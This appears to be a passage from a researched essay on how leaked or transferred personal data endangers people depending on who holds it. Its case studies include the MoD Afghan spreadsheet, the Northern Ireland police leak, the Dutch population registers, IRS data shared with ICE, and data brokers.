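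### What a service wants foreign data for

Intelligence services rarely explain why they steal data, but in February 2024 someone posted the internal files of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, on a public website. The Record's *Leaked documents open the lid on China's commercial hacking industry* describes leaked contracts with public agencies, a repository of targets and years of staff chats. Two i-Soon employees confirmed the leak to the Associated Press. The files don't include the stolen data, but many list the kinds of data i-Soon had obtained and how deep its access went, according to Krebs on Security.

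In one draft contract, i-Soon offered to help the Xinjiang police track Uyghurs in Central and Southeast Asia. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the company said it had access to hacked airline, phone and government data from several countries. i-Soon may have exaggerated to make a sale, and a draft doesn't show that the police bought the service, but it does show what the company thought they would pay for. The Xinjiang police have no interest in nearly everyone in a stolen airline database, but they can threaten a Uyghur passenger's relatives at home, and some governments in the region send Uyghurs back to China.

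The company's customers also wanted to find people in China. Mareike Ohlberg, a researcher who reviewed some of the documents, told the Associated Press that the authorities "have a big interest in tracking down users who are based in China". For someone in Chengdu who criticises the government on a foreign website under a false name, a theft from that website may be the most dangerous theft, because the police are close by, as they were for the Saudi aid worker who ran an anonymous Twitter account in Riyadh.

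In March 2025 US prosecutors charged 12 Chinese nationals, including i-Soon employees and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police. *12 Chinese hackers and officials charged by U.S. prosecutors* (Tucker and Kang, 2025) reports that the targets included dissidents, news organisations and universities. Prosecutors say the ministry chose some of the targets and received what the hackers stole (CKPGToday, *US charges Chinese hackers, government officials in broad cyberespionage campaign*, 2025). The charges may never come to trial. If they are true, the holder of stolen data can be the police force of the country where a critic's parents live, as well as a foreign spy agency.

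### Killing at a distance

Israel has no police in Iran, but it has killed many people there. In August 2025 the New York Times reported that Israel had found a secret meeting of Iran's top security officials during that June's war by hacking their bodyguards' phones. The officials had left their own phones behind. Israeli aircraft bombed the bunker where they were meeting. The officials escaped, but some of the guards died.

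On February 28, 2026, an American and Israeli airstrike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Financial Times then reported that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and was sending the footage to servers in Israel. The News International (2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. One camera showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked. Israeli analysts used the footage to compile files on the guards' home addresses, working hours and assignments, according to The Dallas Express. The analysts used algorithms to process the footage and a great deal of other intelligence.

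The strike on Khamenei relied on a CIA human source as well as hacked traffic cameras, Berman reports in *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*. According to Lawfare, the attackers chose the time of the strike when they learned that Khamenei would meet senior officials that Saturday morning, and they used the cameras and hacked phone networks to confirm that the meeting was going ahead. Israel also interfered with nearby phone towers so that anyone trying to warn the guards would get a busy signal, according to The Jewish Chronicle.

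The main points are probably true. According to Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*, the Associated Press had two anonymous sources of its own for the hacked cameras. An Israeli official also described the system in a report carried by ABC15. But all these people may have wanted to impress Iran with what Israel can do, or to credit the cameras with some of an informant's work.

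These killings show that a holder without local police can still be dangerous. They are consistent with the claim about coercive reach, because aircraft can give a state reach where it has no police. But if every victim of a distant state counts, after the fact, as someone it could reach, no killing could be evidence against the claim. Reach therefore has to be judged beforehand, from things like the holder's weapons, agents and willingness to start a war. After June 2025, anyone judging it this way would have rated Israel's reach in Tehran very high.

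The cameras are also a rare case of two holders having the same footage. Iran's authorities used them to identify and pursue protesters. A student who marched past one had every reason to fear the Iranian police and almost none to fear the Israelis, while the reverse was true for Khamenei. The two holders differed mainly in motive, since Israel could have bombed the student's flat too. Acting on the footage was also harder for Israel. Police can arrest a student in an afternoon, but killing Khamenei took Israel and the United States years of spying and a willingness to go to war. A distant state will do that for only a few targets, although its bombs may also kill people near them who are in nobody's files.

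### How much does the silence mean?

If the OPM breach had exposed the average person in the files to a large risk of force, the harm would have been too widespread to keep secret. The number of CIA sources in China in 2010 is secret, but if there were 100 and the authorities killed or jailed 20 of them, the risk to each was one in five. At that rate, China would have had to kill or jail 4.3 million of the 21.5 million people in the OPM files. Even a risk of one in 10,000 would mean 2,150 victims, whose families and colleagues would surely have noticed. Most people in the files have therefore been safe from force so far, and China's lack of reach and its lack of interest in them could each explain why.

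A much smaller number of deaths could easily stay secret. If a Chinese operative recognised a CIA officer in Africa and followed the officer to a meeting with a Chinese official, China might then have imprisoned the official. Twenty such cases would equal the lower estimates for the network that China destroyed, and the public might know nothing about them. The victims would not be among the 21.5 million people in the personnel files, so a study of those people would miss them.

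This kind of harm also takes years to become public. The Chinese authorities had finished dismantling the CIA's network by the end of 2012, but the first press account appeared in 2017. The surveillance of CIA officers in Africa and Europe began around 2013, and Foreign Policy described it in 2020. With a similar delay of five to seven years, the public would learn of any comparable losses from Salt Typhoon between about 2029 and 2031. The lack of public reports in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has come to harm.

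More time has passed since the OPM theft, and most of the fraud it was going to cause has probably happened. But some of the data will stay useful for decades. Clapper called the theft "a gift that's going to keep on giving for years". Someone who applied for a clearance at 25 in 2014 could still be working for the government in 2045. If she later joins the CIA and flies to Beijing under another name, her fingerprints could give her away at passport control, where Chinese police could arrest her.

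## Did leaked lists of names endanger people with armed enemies nearby?

Officials accidentally released one list of police officers in Belfast and another of Afghans who had worked for the British army. An American clerk whose personnel file ends up in Beijing is an ocean away from the Chinese police, but these Afghans were within the Taliban's reach, and the Belfast officers live in the same city as people who want to kill them. If coercive reach makes data dangerous, these leaks should have been among the worst on record. For almost two years, the British government believed this about the Afghan list, but it then accepted a review that argued the Taliban had little need for it.

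### The Afghan spreadsheet

After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, many Afghans who had worked with British forces applied to move to Britain. In February 2022 an official at the Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside the government to get help checking some applications. The official thought it held 150 names. According to the UK government's *Oral statement to Parliament*, it held personal information on 18,714 applicants, including names, contact details and sometimes information about relatives. AfghanEvac's *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026) explains that most of this was hidden from a casual viewer, and that the sender apparently didn't know a spreadsheet could hide data this way.

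*UK Defence Committee blames MoD for leak of 25,000 afghans' data* (Hasrat, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that gives a larger total of about 25,000 applicants. The file had 33,000 lines and named family members as well as applicants, so the larger figure probably includes some relatives. The lower figure is the better count of applicants, but it leaves out other people whose details were in the file.

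The ministry had rejected more than 15,700 of the applicants, some of them wrongly. It later overturned 884 refusals of former "Triples", members of two Afghan commando units that worked closely with British special forces.

The ministry learned of the leak on August 14, 2023, when an anonymous Facebook user posted details of ten people from the list and claimed to have all 33,000 lines. The list had been outside the ministry's control for 18 months by then.

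### Two years of secrecy

The ministry asked the High Court to ban reporting of the leak, and on September 1 a judge went further and granted a super-injunction, which also made it illegal to reveal that the ban existed. The fear was that the Taliban would look for the list if they heard about it, and use it to find people and kill or torture them.

Secrecy gave the government time to move people out, but it also kept everyone else on the list from learning that they might need to hide. In *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited*, Chamberlain (2025), the judge who took over the case, describes trying to end the ban in May 2024. The ministry expected the Taliban to get the list within months or years, and he thought people would be better off hearing about it from the British than from a "knock on the door by the Taliban". The Court of Appeal overruled him, reasoning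 that publicity would make it virtually certain that the Taliban got the list, and that people without an offer of relocation would have no time to benefit from a public outcry.

In December 2023 the government began a secret relocation scheme, the Afghan Response Route, for people on the list who were at high risk but didn't qualify under the existing rules. It started with about 200 applicants and their families. By October 2024 it covered about 3,000 applicants, or some 24,000 people including their families. Full Fact's *What is the cost of the UK’s Afghan resettlement schemes?* quotes the defence secretary as saying in July 2025 that 900 applicants and 3,600 relatives were in Britain or on their way, at a cost of about £400 million.

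### What the Taliban already knew

Early in 2025 the ministry brought in a former deputy chief of Defence Intelligence to reassess the danger. In *The Independent Policy Review*, Rimmer (2025) mainly examined whether the Taliban were trying to hunt down people linked to the old government and its allies, and whether a lack of data was holding them back.

Rimmer found that killings and torture continued but saw little evidence of an organised campaign of revenge. The UN had recorded 800 violations against former officials and soldiers between August 2021 and June 2023, and most of the detailed evidence came from the first months of Taliban rule. By 2025 the Taliban seemed more concerned with current resistance than with whom people had worked for before 2021. Some of the killings probably grew out of local feuds.

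The Taliban had inherited the old government's records, including army and police payrolls, pension files, soldiers' medical records and biometric databases. One payroll system held about half a million records, each with at least 40 pieces of information, and listed people's relatives and tribal elders. In the autumn of 2021 the Taliban used employment records to find and execute former members of the security forces. Rimmer also thought that neighbours in close-knit communities usually knew who had worked for the foreigners. He therefore called the leaked list a "piece of a puzzle" and not a "smoking gun".

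The Taliban's coercive reach was enormous. That is consistent with this argument, which is that the leak changed little because the Taliban could already identify most of the people on the list.

Rimmer had no clear evidence that the Taliban had the list, but he couldn't rule out that it would put some people in more danger, for instance by confirming what neighbours only suspected. He also thought the government might have made the list more attractive to the Taliban by obtaining a super-injunction and setting up an expensive relocation scheme.

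Rimmer concluded that the list was "unlikely" to change someone's existing exposure "substantially", and that the Taliban were unlikely to target anyone merely for being on it. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the chairman asked him whether "unlikely" meant a risk of 25 to 35 percent, as British intelligence analysts normally use the word. Rimmer replied that he had used it as an ordinary person would and had deliberately not given a percentage.

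Suppose that 10,000 people on the list were still within the Taliban's reach, and that the leak raised each person's annual chance of being killed by one in 1,000. Most people would call that a small change in individual risk, but it would mean ten more deaths a year. The Afghan human rights group Rawadari documented 91 killings of former government employees and their relatives in 2024, up from 83 the year before, and often couldn't establish the reason. Nobody could detect ten extra deaths in figures like these. Rimmer could therefore be right about the typical person on the list even if the leak caused dozens of deaths.

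Chamberlain received the review on June 25, 2025, and concluded that it "fundamentally undermine[d]" the evidence for keeping the leak secret. The government closed the relocation scheme and asked him to lift the super-injunction, which he did at noon on July 15. He kept a narrower ban on publishing the personal data.

He also observed that the new assessment was very different from the ones the courts had relied on since 2023. The passage of time partly explains the difference. The review describes Afghanistan in spring 2025, but the file leaked six months after the Taliban takeover, when revenge killings were more common. The review is therefore much weaker evidence of how dangerous the list was in 2022.

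### People missing from the old records

The Afghan government's records did not cover everyone on the list. In December 2025 Sara de Jong, a politics professor who co-founded a charity for Afghan interpreters, told the House of Commons Defence Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that interpreters, drivers and mechanics had worked directly for the British army, so the Afghan government had no files on them. Rafi Hottak, a former interpreter, also testified that many of these people hadn't told even close relatives what they did.

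Rimmer could reply that the neighbours knew anyway, and for some jobs they probably did. The EU asylum agency's report *Persons formerly affiliated with foreign forces* cites de Jong's own view that cleaners, drivers and guards often came from the area around a base and were known there. But other staff came from further away. The spreadsheet could expose an interpreter from Kabul who spent two years with British troops in Helmand and told his neighbours he was a trader.

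When MPs asked Rimmer about such groups, he said a detailed assessment of each was outside the terms of his review. He also hadn't gone through the data line by line.

Inherited records also go out of date. A payroll from 2021 may show that a man was a commando, but not where he is hiding in 2024. A joint media investigation cited by the EUAA found that three former special forces soldiers had been tortured for their colleagues' contact details. The torturers would have had little reason to do this if the Taliban's files had been good enough to find those colleagues. The leaked spreadsheet did contain contact details, although many Afghans had since destroyed their phones and changed their email addresses.

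One of Rimmer's sources disagreed with him. Person A, an anonymous caseworker who had raised the alarm about the leak in 2023, said the Taliban were deliberately killing people linked to Britain and had a special unit, Yarmouk 60, to hunt them. Rimmer looked for corroboration and warned ministers that he might be wrong, but he found nothing to confirm these claims. Person A later gave Parliament a dossier of 200 people allegedly killed after the breach.

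### The 49 reported deaths

The best-known evidence that the leak killed people comes from a survey by Refugee Legal Support, a British charity, with de Jong and the criminologist Victoria Canning. The University of York's *New research reveals human cost of Ministry of Defence Afghan data leak* (2025) says they surveyed 350 Afghans in Dari, Pashto and English. The ministry had told 231 of them that the leak had exposed their data. Of that group, 200 reported personal risks or threats to their families, and 49 said a relative or colleague had died as a direct result.

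The headline of Forces News' *MOD data breach linked to deaths of 49 Afghans* gives 49 as the number of deaths, but it is the number of people who reported a death. Two former colleagues could have reported the same death, and one person could have lost several relatives. The breakdown is also uncertain. The EUAA, citing the evidence the charity submitted to Parliament, says 21 people reported a relative's death and 28 reported a colleague's, while Byline Times' *The Afghan Data Breach Victims Who Say They Have Been Abandoned* (2026) reverses the two numbers.

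The 49 make up 21 percent of the respondents the ministry had notified. If the same share of all 18,714 applicants knew a victim, that would be about 4,000 people. The joint media investigation found just over 110 killings of former members of the security forces between 2023 and mid-2025, which its reporters considered an undercount. The two figures may be compatible, because a single dead commando might have 40 former comrades on the list. But a refugee charity's survey is likely to attract the people who have suffered most, so its percentages may not hold for all applicants.

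It is even harder to show that the leak caused a death. Byline Times reports on Hikmatullah, a former interpreter who came to Britain in 2021. The Taliban took his brother prisoner in Afghanistan and beat him, breaking his back in three places. When Hikmatullah later learned of the leak, it seemed to explain the attack, and it may well do so. But Hikmatullah had also been a bodyguard to two Afghan presidents, and his brother had worked as an engineer for the international forces, so the Taliban had other ways to find out about both men.

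De Jong, Hottak and a journalist who had investigated the leak all told MPs that they couldn't prove a link in particular cases. Hottak, a former interpreter, conceded, "We cannot always prove which case traces back to the leak" (*Written evidence submitted by Mohammad Rafi Hottak*, 2025). De Jong blamed part of the difficulty on the super-injunction. People who learn about a leak years later have to search their memories for events it might explain, and they have lost the chance to record those events as they happened.

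The number of killings could also understate the danger. Britain and other countries had already evacuated many of the people most likely to be killed. By May 2025, 16,156 people affected by the leak, including applicants' relatives, had reached the UK. Many of those left behind were moving from house to house, separated from their families. Hiding may be keeping them alive, but it is also a serious harm.

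Everyone on the spreadsheet had applied by January 7, 2022, so researchers could compare them with people who had done similar jobs but applied a week or two too late to be on it. The comparison should be limited to those who applied shortly before the cutoff. If the leak mattered, the Taliban should have searched, detained and killed more of the earlier group. Researchers would have to account for other leaks and for Britain evacuating some people because they were on the list. Even so, this would come much closer to an answer than asking victims what they think caused the attack.

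The government shows little sign of wanting to do this. When an MP asked how it was monitoring harm to people on the list, Sandher-Jones (2025), in *Afghanistan*, replied for the ministry mainly by quoting Rimmer's conclusions.

### What the parliamentary inquiries found

Two committees of MPs have investigated the leak. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, reported in November 2025. By then the ministry had disclosed 49 data breaches at the unit handling Afghan applications (the match with the 49 survey responses is a coincidence). According to Wired-Gov's summary of the report, the ministry lacked adequate systems to handle so much sensitive information and had not learned from earlier breaches. The ministry estimated the cost of the secret scheme at about £850 million, but EIN notes that auditors didn't have enough evidence to trust the figure.

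The House of Commons Defence Committee followed in July 2026 with *Shifting heaven and earth* (2026), which called the leak a "foreseeable systemic failure" (Markson, 2026, *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find*). According to AfghanEvac's summary, the committee found the Rimmer review coherent, independent and fair to the evidence Rimmer had received, and thought such a review should have been done much sooner. But the MPs had heard from a wider range of people, who said the Taliban were still targeting Britain's former allies, perhaps increasingly. The committee concluded that the review shouldn't be the final word on the danger to Afghans.

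Rimmer makes a good case that the list added little to the danger facing former soldiers and officials whose files the Taliban already had, but a much weaker one for people who had worked directly for the British.

### The police in Northern Ireland

On August 8, 2023, six days before the Ministry of Defence learned of its leak, the Police Service of Northern Ireland made a very similar mistake. Someone had used freedom of information law to ask how many people it employed at each rank and grade. The force replied on a public website with a spreadsheet that contained a hidden sheet on all 9,483 officers and staff. The sheet gave their surnames, initials, ranks or grades, departments and places of work, but not their first names or home addresses. The file was online for less than three hours. Within a week, the chief constable said he was confident that dissident republicans had it.

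Dissident republicans are small armed groups, such as the New IRA, that reject the 1998 peace agreement. In February 2023 gunmen shot and badly wounded a senior detective, John Caldwell, after he finished coaching a children's football team in Omagh. Police officers routinely check under their cars for bombs, and many hide their work from neighbours and even relatives. Catholic officers often have the most reason to hide it, because dissidents regard them as traitors and some of these officers have family in the areas where the groups are strongest.

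A surname, an initial and a police station can be enough to expose someone who hides their police work. "J. Smith" reveals little, but a rare surname may belong to a single family in a town, and an acquaintance who already had suspicions could now check them. The list also showed who worked in intelligence and surveillance, including about 40 people based at MI5's headquarters in Northern Ireland, according to newspaper reports at the time.

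Within days, someone put up pages from the list, with the names removed, near a Sinn Féin office in Belfast, beside a picture of the party's policing spokesman. Sinn Féin supports the police, and the display looked like a threat to the politician as well as to officers. Detectives soon charged a man with possessing documents likely to be useful to terrorists.

In the first month or so, nearly 4,000 officers and staff contacted the force about their safety. According to early reports, more than 50 were off sick because of the leak and at least one had resigned. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, heard from people who had moved house, cut themselves off from relatives or completely changed their routines. One had spent more than £1,000 on cameras and lighting, and still got up at night to check every noise. The chief constable resigned that September,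 although the immediate cause was a court ruling about his treatment of two junior officers.

The force told MPs that extra security and legal claims could cost it up to £240 million. By 2025 the authorities expected to need about £119 million for compensation alone. The regulator fined the force £750,000 and said the fine would have been £5.6 million without its policy of reducing fines for public bodies because taxpayers end up paying them.

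Nobody has publicly traced a shooting or bombing to the list. Such attacks were already rare. Dissidents killed two of the force's officers between its creation in 2001 and the leak, the second in 2011. With around 7,000 officers, that is roughly one death per 75,000 officers a year. The rate is low partly because the groups are small and the police watch them closely, and partly because officers work hard to stay anonymous. The leak threatened that anonymity but did not make the groups larger or weaken police surveillance of them.

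### How much does one more list add?

A leaked list adds the most danger when its holder can hurt people but doesn't yet know who they are. The table uses invented numbers for three people, loosely based on the formula for expected harm. The Afghan soldier was on the old government's payroll, the interpreter worked far from home and told nobody, and the Belfast officer's neighbours think he works for the council.

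| Person | Chance the enemy knows, before and after the leak | Yearly chance of attack once known | Increase in risk | Added risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghan soldier | 90%, then 95% | 1 in 500 | 1.06 times | 1 in 10,000 |
| Afghan interpreter | 10%, then 60% | 1 in 500 | 6 times | 1 in 1,000 |
| Belfast officer | 1%, then 30% | 1 in 10,000 | 30 times | 1 in 34,000 |

The soldier is in the most danger overall, but hardly any of it comes from the leak. The officer's risk rises thirtyfold but stays low, because the dissidents can attack very few of the people they identify. The leak adds the most risk for the interpreter, because the Taliban have great power over him and didn't know about him before. On these numbers, the leak would add ten times as much risk for an interpreter as for a soldier on the same spreadsheet, under the same regime. An average for the whole list could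 hide this difference, especially if most of the people on it were in the old records.

The officer's small added risk also shows why deaths are a poor measure of the harm in Northern Ireland. People moved house and stopped seeing relatives because they feared being attacked. Most of them never would have been, but they had no safe way to find out who would. This kind of harm depends on an armed enemy nearby, but it can affect thousands of people even when that enemy is too weak to attack more than one or two.

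Police staff also had a much better chance to protect themselves than the Afghans did. They heard about their leak on the day it happened and could ask for advice, fit cameras or move. These precautions may have prevented attacks. The ministry did not tell the Afghans about their leak until 23 months after discovering it. Even then, it did not say which of their details had leaked, and it advised them to take measures such as securing their email. Britain had closed its resettlement schemes to new applicants two weeks earlier.

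## What changes when data pass to a new holder?

The Taliban hunted down former soldiers with the help of employment records from the government they had overthrown. That government had compiled the records to run its army and police, and in 2020 its soldiers had little reason to fear them. Anyone who judged the danger then by who held the data would have badly underestimated it.

Data can pass from one holder to another, which is a serious problem for the claim that danger depends on the holder's coercive reach. An invader can seize a country's files, and one government agency can pass records to another. A state can force a company to hand data over, or a broker can sell them to whoever pays.

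### The Dutch population registers

Dutch municipalities had kept registers of their residents since 1850, and from 1938 they kept a separate card for each person. The cards showed who belonged to a Jewish congregation, and residents had to report every change of address. Germany invaded in May 1940. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that 27 percent of the 140,000 people in the Netherlands whom the Nazis considered fully Jewish survived the occupation, compared with 60 percent in Belgium and 75 percent in France. Many historians partly blame the registers for the low Dutch survival rate.

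Tammes (2009) explains in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* that the Germans planned to take a list of Jews from the existing files. Jacob Lentz, the Dutch official in charge of the registers, objected that the cards did not show ancestry and that tracing everyone's grandparents would take years. In January 1941 the Germans instead ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to register. Very few people refused, and many assumed that officials could find the information in existing files anyway. The old records may therefore have done harm before anyone searched them, by making refusal look pointless.

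Clerks then marked the cards of Jewish residents with a "J" and a metal clip. In 1942 the municipalities sent the deportation office new lists with current addresses. Most Jews either got a summons in the post or were at home when the police came for them.

Tammes found surprisingly little evidence that all this raised the death toll. He compared 21 countries and territories that the Nazis occupied or that collaborated with them. Where the authorities registered Jews before deporting them, the share killed ranged from 18 percent in Bulgaria to 92 percent in the Greek town of Kavala. Where they registered nobody, it was over 90 percent everywhere except Denmark. If anything, the share killed was higher where there was less registration, though the difference was not statistically significant.

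This is good evidence that the killers did not need a register, but much weaker evidence that registers made no difference where they existed. In Lithuania and Ukraine, the killing squads could identify Jews in other ways, because Jews often lived close together and local people pointed them out. Denmark had no list and few willing informers, and more than 90 percent of its Jews survived. But they were also warned in time and Sweden was a short boat trip away, so we can't attribute their survival entirely to the missing list.

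Tammes also compared Dutch municipalities, which all registered their Jewish residents in much the same way. Croes reports that 52 percent of these residents survived in Enschede and 12 percent in Winschoten. Tammes regards such differences as stronger evidence against the registers' importance. Uniform registration can't explain why survival rates differed between towns, but it could still have raised the death rate in all of them.

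Local differences suggest that policing also mattered. Croes found that fewer Jews survived where more of the local police were pro-German. At least 28,000 Jews went into hiding, and the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of them. Once people were in hiding, a card with their old address was of limited use, so whether they were caught depended more on informers and on how hard the police looked.

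In March 1943, members of the Dutch resistance set fire to Amsterdam's population register, and in April 1944 British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that held most of the original registration forms. By then, the Germans had deported most of the people listed on them.

### Biometric records in Afghanistan

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they captured some of the American military's handheld scanners, which record people's faces, fingerprints and irises. The central American database held data on at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan, according to Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*. Two members of the US military said that a single scanner could store several thousand profiles, which could include the American agency a person worked for.

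That November, Taliban fighters detained a former army commander for 12 days, took his fingerprints and scanned his irises with one of these devices. He said they told him they would kill him if the scan confirmed he had been a soldier, but they found no match. The Taliban had complete power over him, and he may have survived because his record was missing or they could not access it.

It is unclear how much of the data the Taliban can use. A former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that staff had lost access to the army and police pay system a week before Kabul fell, and that they believed the Americans had removed its servers. Another former official said the Taliban did have access. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* reports the same uncertainty, although the British review of the leaked Afghan list later included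 biometric databases among the records the Taliban had inherited.

A new holder may also capture a database without being able to run it. The Taliban reportedly detained two senior employees of a company that maintained one of the systems, to force the company to keep maintaining it, but the company refused.

One judge said that Taliban fighters had looked for her at her mother's house, whose address was only in the Supreme Court's payroll system. A relative or neighbour could have told them, so this doesn't prove that they used the payroll data. Unlike an address, a biometric record can still endanger someone who moves to another city under a new name, because their fingerprints stay the same.

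### Records in occupied Ukraine

On January 14, 2022, six weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers defaced Ukrainian government websites with a message telling Ukrainians to "be afraid and expect the worst". American prosecutors later charged five Russian military intelligence officers and a civilian. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Russian GRU Officers and One Civilian Charged* lists the Motor Insurance Bureau among the networks they attacked. It also mentions stolen data, including patients' health records, but does not identify the agencies the data came from.

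Accounts conflict on whether the hackers took the insurance data. Ukrainian officials said at the time that the hackers had not got into the register of vehicle owners, according to Ukrinform's *Personal data of Ukrainian citizens not affected in latest cyber attack*. Zetter's *What We Know and Don’t Know about the Cyberattacks Against Ukraine* reports that one of them said the hackers had deleted some data from a public portal but left the databases behind it intact. But that April, another senior official told the Associated Press that the hackers had taken up to 80 percent of the policies. The military analyst Jack Watling told the agency that such data would be very useful to an occupier because they show what people drive and where they live.

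No public case seems to exist of Russian forces finding someone through the stolen policies, and they may not have needed the policies. According to *Preliminary Lessons from Russia’s Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2023), they seized tax, health, housing, police and school records in the towns they occupied, along with the files of insurers and utility companies. Russian intelligence officers used the records to work out who lived where, who was related to whom and who had worked for the Ukrainian state. Soldiers then went from house to house to check the records against the people they found. They interrogated and sometimes tortured those they suspected of resisting. This account relies heavily on unnamed Ukrainian officials.

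Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a fairly good test of coercive reach because the front line limited whom Russia could detain. Before the invasion, Russia had drawn up a list of Ukrainians to capture or kill. Most lived in places that Russian troops never took, such as Kyiv and Odesa, and Watling and colleagues found that they stayed out of Russia's reach. But some officials on the Ukrainian side of the line had family in Russian-held territory, and the Russians detained relatives to put pressure on those officials.

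### From the tax office to the deportation agency

Data can also move within a single government. Many immigrants without legal status file US tax returns, and for decades the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) encouraged them to. The law makes returns confidential, and Congress strengthened that protection in 1976, after President Nixon's White House tried to use tax records against its opponents.

In April 2025 the IRS agreed to share taxpayers' details with the immigration agency ICE, which then asked for details on 1.28 million people. The IRS could verify only 47,289 of them, fewer than 4 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Mistakenly Shares Data on Thousands of Immigrants With ICE* (2026). One probable reason is that the law lets investigators of non-tax crimes obtain an address only if their request already includes one. In effect, ICE could use the IRS to check or update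 an address, but not to find someone if it had no idea where they were.

The IRS did not follow this rule. *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing* (Lucas, 2026) reports a judge's finding that the IRS had shared almost 43,000 addresses without confirming that ICE had supplied a valid address. That is roughly nine in ten of the people it had verified. Bloomberg Law's *U.S. District Court Finds IRS Violated Confidentiality Laws by Sharing Taxpayer Addresses* (2026) reports that in some cases the address ICE supplied was clearly deficient.

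Courts have treated the agreement and the way the IRS carried it out as separate questions (Congressional Research Service, *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*). In February 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to restrict sharing under the agreement. But in November 2025, a lower court had blocked the IRS's procedure for handling the requests. The appeals court unanimously upheld that order in September 2026, according to Bramwell (2026) in *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*. A judge in Massachusetts issued a separate block.

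These orders came too late for the people whose addresses ICE had received in August 2025. A court can forbid officers from using an address they have already seen, but it is hard to check whether they obey.

In the summer of 2025 the government also gave ICE access to data on the roughly 79 million people enrolled in Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes. A judge blocked this in 20 states that had sued, but in December he allowed the sharing of basic details such as addresses. In January 2026 404 Media reported that ICE officers had a map tool showing possible targets for deportation, which drew some of its addresses from the health department. The Department of Agriculture also demanded states' records on people who receive food stamps, and another judge stopped it from punishing the states that refused.

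There seems to be no public count of arrests that came from the tax or health records. ICE has other ways to find people, so the effect on deportations is unknown.

The US government could deport these immigrants both before and after April 2025, so its coercive reach hardly changed. But the transfer changed which officials could see their addresses. Tax officials want people to pay tax and have no interest in removing them from the country, whereas ICE's job is to remove people. Treating "the US government" as a single holder would therefore hide the most important part of the transfer.

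### Forcing a company to hand over data

In April 2004 Shi Tao, a journalist in the Chinese city of Changsha, used a Yahoo account to email a website in New York about an official order on how newspapers should handle the 15th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Two days later, state security officers asked Yahoo's Beijing office for the account's records. Yahoo supplied the records, which included an internet address that led to his newspaper's office. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison, and he served more than eight.

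Yahoo was an American company and did not want anyone jailed. But it had an office in Beijing, and its top lawyer told Congress that employees there could have faced prison for refusing to hand over records. China could therefore coerce the data's holder, Yahoo, as well as Shi Tao. If he had lived in Canada, the Chinese government could still have obtained his records, but its police could not have arrested him.

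When Google opened a Chinese search site in 2006, it kept its email service outside the country so that the Chinese police could not easily obtain users' accounts. The police could arrest a Gmail user in Changsha as easily as a Yahoo user, but no Google employee nearby could give them the account. Access was still not impossible. In January 2010 Google disclosed that hackers in China had tried to break into the Gmail accounts of human rights activists, apparently with little success.

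Some governments have data localisation rules, which require companies to keep data, staff or both within the country. Since 2015 Russian law has required companies to store Russians' personal data in Russia, and the authorities blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for not complying. Apple has kept its Chinese customers' cloud data with a state-owned company in Guizhou province since 2018. Governments often justify such rules as protection from foreign spies, but the rules also move a dissident's data from a distant holder to one that the local police can give orders to.

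A government's ability to reach a company's staff can matter more than where the company's servers are. In September 2021, according to the Washington Post, Russian agents went to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and gave her 24 hours to take down an opposition voting app or go to prison. Google removed the app. Democracies also use their power over companies, usually with more legal checks. Under a 2018 law, American courts can order US companies to produce data they control, even if the servers are in Ireland.

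### Buying data

Police can sometimes buy data that they can't force a company to hand over. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's location records from a phone company. But brokers sell police similar records collected by phone apps. *Statement for the Record* (Laperruque, 2025) lists the FBI, ICE, the National Security Agency and the IRS among the reported buyers, along with state and local police. Laperruque, who works for a civil liberties group that wants Congress to ban the practice, points out that nobody would expect a phone company to accept $100 in place of a warrant.

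The purchases also get around a 2015 law that Congress passed after the Snowden disclosures. The law ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records and required the government to ask for specific records, but an agency can still collect data in bulk by buying a broker's whole dataset.

Brokers also sell to private customers, some of whom are dangerous. In 1999 Liam Youens, who had been obsessed with Amy Boyer since school, paid an online investigation service called Docusearch $109 for the address of her workplace in Nashua, New Hampshire. The address was apparently not in any database, so a subcontractor rang Boyer and tricked her into revealing it. Youens already had a gun, a car and a motive, so the address was all he needed from the broker. He waited for Boyer outside the office, shot her dead and killed himself.

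It is less clear whether a data broker helped the attacker in a more recent case. On June 14, 2025, a gunman dressed as a police officer killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband at their home, and badly wounded the state senator John Hoffman and his wife at theirs. The FBI said the suspect, Vance Boelter, had notebooks with the names of more than 45 officials and a list of 11 websites that find people's addresses. But news reports at the time said Hortman's address was on her campaign website and Hoffman's was on an official page, so the gunman might have found both without a broker.

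People-search sites probably make the most difference for someone whose address is otherwise hard to find, such as a woman who has moved to escape a violent husband. A shop assistant who learns her address by chance is no threat to her, but if he sells it to one of these sites, her husband can buy it.

### TikTok in the other direction

The US government's case against TikTok was also about who might hold the data later. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban the app unless ByteDance, its Chinese parent, gave up control. TikTok had about 170 million American users, and Chinese law can require companies to help the intelligence services. The government feared that China would get the data and use them to track federal employees, blackmail people and spy on companies. The justices thought it was enough that the government had reasonably inferred that China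 might do this, and did not require proof that it already had.

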